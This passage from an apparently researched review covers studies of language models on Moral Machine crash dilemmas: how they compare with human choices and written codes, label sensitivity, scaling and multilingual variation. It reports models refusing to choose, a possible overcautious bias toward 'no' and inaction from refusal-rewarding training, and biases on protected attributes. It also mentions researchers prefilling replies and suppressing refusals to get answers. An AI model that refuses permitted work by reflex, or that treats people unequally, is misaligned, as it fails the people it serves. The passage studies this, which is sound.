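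How often a document fails can therefore depend on who reads it. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of evaluators had to object, and 49.4% of the time when one objection was enough. Human readers might agree more than these evaluators did. Courts handle this problem with a final interpreter whose rulings bind everyone else, and a company could publish such rulings for its own document.

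Where the documents allowed more than one response, models from different companies chose differently. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while Grok and the OpenAI models tended to prioritize efficiency. The developer ends up deciding what the written rules leave open, as with the gaps in the German code for cars.

### Language models on Moral Machine cases

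Several researchers have presented the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas to language models as text. Few of these models were trained to answer crash dilemmas, so the tests show what they picked up from general text and later training. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 broadly shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising than people.

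bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models, most of which answered 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. They calculated the same nine effects that the original researchers had calculated for people. An effect of 0.6 for numbers, about the human figure, means sparing the larger group 80% of the time. GPT-4's effect was above 0.9, which means more than 95%. Claude 3 Opus and two related models had an effect of 0.7 in favour of women, or 85%, where people's is about 0.1, or 55%.

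By contrast, the effect of age was smaller in most GPT-4o models (0.2) and in the later versions of GPT-3.5 (close to zero) than in people (about 0.5). On this one point, those versions of GPT-3.5 were closer to the German code than to the public.

To summarize the nine effects, the researchers measured each model's distance from people. They squared the nine differences, added them up and took the square root. The distance has no natural scale, so it helps to calculate it for two imaginary models. One answers at random, so that all its effects are zero. The other matches people exactly, except that it ignores age, gender, fitness and social status. People's effects for those four are about 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so its distance is

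√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = √0.39 ≈ 0.62

| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 0.6 |
| Imaginary model that ignores personal features | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Imaginary model that answers at random | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.0 |

A model that treated people equally and agreed with the public about everything else would thus score no better than the closest real model, whose answers still depended on gender and law-abidingness more than people's do. This distance counts obeying the German code on personal features as an error, so LaCroix's objection to such benchmarks applies to it. Claude 3 Opus was about as far from people's choices as a model choosing at random would be, but the cause was strong preferences that people don't share, rather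 than a lack of preferences.

### Preferences that depend on a label

Some of these apparent moral preferences may be effects of how the options are labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced Takemoto's result for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model then nearly always chose "(B)" or failed to choose, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

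Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's data set was uneven, which can make a model that favours one label seem to have moral views. Suppose a model always picks Case 1, and Case 1 spares the young in 60% of the dilemmas about age. The model then spares the young 60% of the time, an effect of 0.2, even though age played no part in its choices. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some models chose more or less at random on several factors. Small changes to the prompt could shift the preferences of every model they tested.

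This matters for the largest study so far. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 configurations of GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and other models, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. (For GPT and Claude, the sizes are outside estimates.) Larger models were closer to people, and the relationship roughly follows a power law:

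*D* ∝ *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>

Here *D* is the distance from people and *S* the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is 21% closer to people (10<sup>−0.10</sup> = 0.79). Halving the distance would take a model about a thousand (2<sup>10</sup>) times as large. Size explains half of the variation between models. Models that write out extended reasoning before they answer were also closer to people, especially if they were small. Newer models were no closer once Takemoto had allowed for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

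Takemoto interprets the power law as the gradual emergence of moral judgement, but part of it may simply reflect larger models' better understanding of the question. The study used the prompts and procedures of the earlier work. With these, a small model that mostly reacts to labels will be about as far from people's choices as the random model, at 1.1 or 1.2, or further if the label it favours happens to coincide with unpopular choices. A larger model will move closer to people's choices just by understanding the question better. Repeating the study with each dilemma in both orders and under several sets of labels would show how much of the slope remains.

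### The same crash in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, presented every dilemma in both orders. They wrote 460 dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and tested 19 models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They compared the answers with those of Moral Machine users in 130 countries, matching languages to countries by number of speakers.

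Their score covers six factors and runs from 0, for perfect agreement, to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o mini did worst because its answers were so extreme, and it spared humans over pets every time. The researchers describe this as a failure to capture the variety in human judgements, but the test settings probably contributed. The researchers made each model always give its most likely answer, so a model that leaned 60% towards the human in every dilemma would have spared the human in all of them, as would a car that always followed the majority of people.

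Scores varied by language, but models did not generally do better in widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, where lower is better. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) likewise found that models' preferences differ from people's and vary with the language of the question. A car whose choice of victim depended on its language setting would be hard to defend, whether it was trained on written rules or on people's choices.

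Jin and colleagues also reworded the dilemmas in five ways for two of the Llama models. At least four of the five versions produced the same answer 75.9% of the time, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin flips. The models were therefore responding to the content, though in about a quarter of cases the wording could easily have changed the outcome.

Many models sometimes declined to choose. GPT-3 did so 12.1% of the time, and newer models did so much more often. The models readily answered questions about humans against pets or many lives against few, but avoided those about gender. To get an answer, Jin and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, ending with "it should save". They also altered four models to suppress refusals, which brought the models' answers closer to people's.

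Developers' written principles may be one cause of those refusals. If so, by excluding the refusals, the researchers removed the effect of the principles before measuring agreement with people's choices. In this format, refusing to pick a victim by gender is about as close as a model can come to the equal treatment that most people chose when Bigman and Gray offered it. Oh and Demberg call such refusals a good response in principle, but they also had to exclude them from the calculation. A future test could explicitly offer models a lottery.

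Jin and colleagues write that the human answers used in their score describe moral preferences and do not prescribe how a system should act.

### Stronger biases than people have

In the Moral Machine tests, models exaggerated some human preferences. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested whether models also exaggerate human biases. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set costs and benefits against a moral rule. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

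When self-interest was at stake, the models were more altruistic than the participants. In the other dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and more strongly than the participants did. This preference is known as omission bias. In a further experiment, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whichever action "no" stood for.

An invented example shows how a bias towards "no" differs from omission bias. Asked whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake, a model answers "no" 80% of the time. Asked whether she should keep quiet about it, the model answers "no" 70% of the time. It therefore recommends reporting 20% of the time under the first wording and 70% under the second. The average, 45%, is its rate of recommending reporting with the effect of wording removed, and the 25-point difference between that average and each rate is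 its bias towards "no". If people recommend reporting 60% of the time under both wordings, the model's omission bias is also 15 points stronger than theirs.

The bias towards "no" is an error on anyone's view. Whether omission bias is an error is more disputable, because some moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Even they could object to a model that is meant to copy people's judgements but shows a stronger omission bias than people do.

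A third experiment used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends, instead of matters of life and death. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models again showed both biases and that the human participants did not.

Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably come from that training. This is plausible because developers reward chatbots for declining risky requests, which could easily teach a model to prefer "no" and inaction in general. But chatbot training usually mixes people's ratings with written principles, so we cannot tell from this result which of the two is responsible.

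Models can also still be biased about protected attributes after training. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of dilemmas about people who differed in these attributes and found significant biases in every model. Open models, which anyone can download, favoured marginalized groups more strongly than closed ones. A developer who wants equal treatment can't assume that a model has learned it, even if some people sympathize with the model's bias.

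### What models say and what they do

Economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences roughly applies to language models too. A model may give one answer when asked for its principle and another when applying it to a case. Oh and Demberg cite work by Röttger and colleagues in which models answered differently when asked whether they supported something than when asked how to handle a concrete situation. The Model Spec results show a related gap between what the developer's document requires and what the models produce.

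Neither finding covers behaviour with real consequences. Every answer in the Moral Machine studies is text about an imaginary car. A model controlling a real car would receive images and distances instead of the words "elderly man", and it might never represent the situation as a choice between two people. People's hypothetical choices are only moderately linked to their behaviour, and there is less reason to assume such a link in a system whose choice can reverse when "Case 1" becomes "(A)". The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and developers have since released more capable ones, which may be more consistent but would need to be tested.

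### Comparing the two targets

None of these studies trains one model on a written code and an otherwise identical model on people's choices. Delphi and the models that follow a specification differ in size, date, data and purpose. The Delphi hybrid comes closer to this comparison because it adds written rules to an otherwise unchanged model, but no version uses the rules alone.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) has the most useful design because it separates the effect of the preferences from the effect of the model. The researchers fine-tuned models to have different normative preferences, gave them Moral Machine dilemmas, and compared their answers with people's. However, the study contrasts rational with moral preferences rather than a public code with the public's choices. The researchers also point out that commercial models such as GPT-4o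 have already been through safety training, which may affect what they learn afterwards.

The same design would work for cars. Researchers could take one open model without chatbot training and make two copies. They would train one copy on people's choices in 5,000 crashes and the other on the German code's verdicts for the same crashes. A lottery would decide any case where the only difference between the options is one the code forbids considering. Researchers would then test both copies on new crashes, each worded several ways, with kinds of victims absent from the training data, such as a teenager or a man in a wheelchair.

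If both copies learned perfectly, the one trained on choices would spare a child over an adult about 90% of the time, and the one trained on the code would do so 50% of the time. Their mistakes could show engineers which target is easier to teach and which fails more dangerously in unfamiliar cases. For example, the copy trained on choices might treat the teenager as a child in one wording and as an adult in another. The copy trained on the code might ignore age but disfavour the man in the wheelchair, because none of its examples had taught it that the ban covers him. Engineers would still have to decide whether a car should spare the child, since even a perfect copy would be correct only by its own standard.
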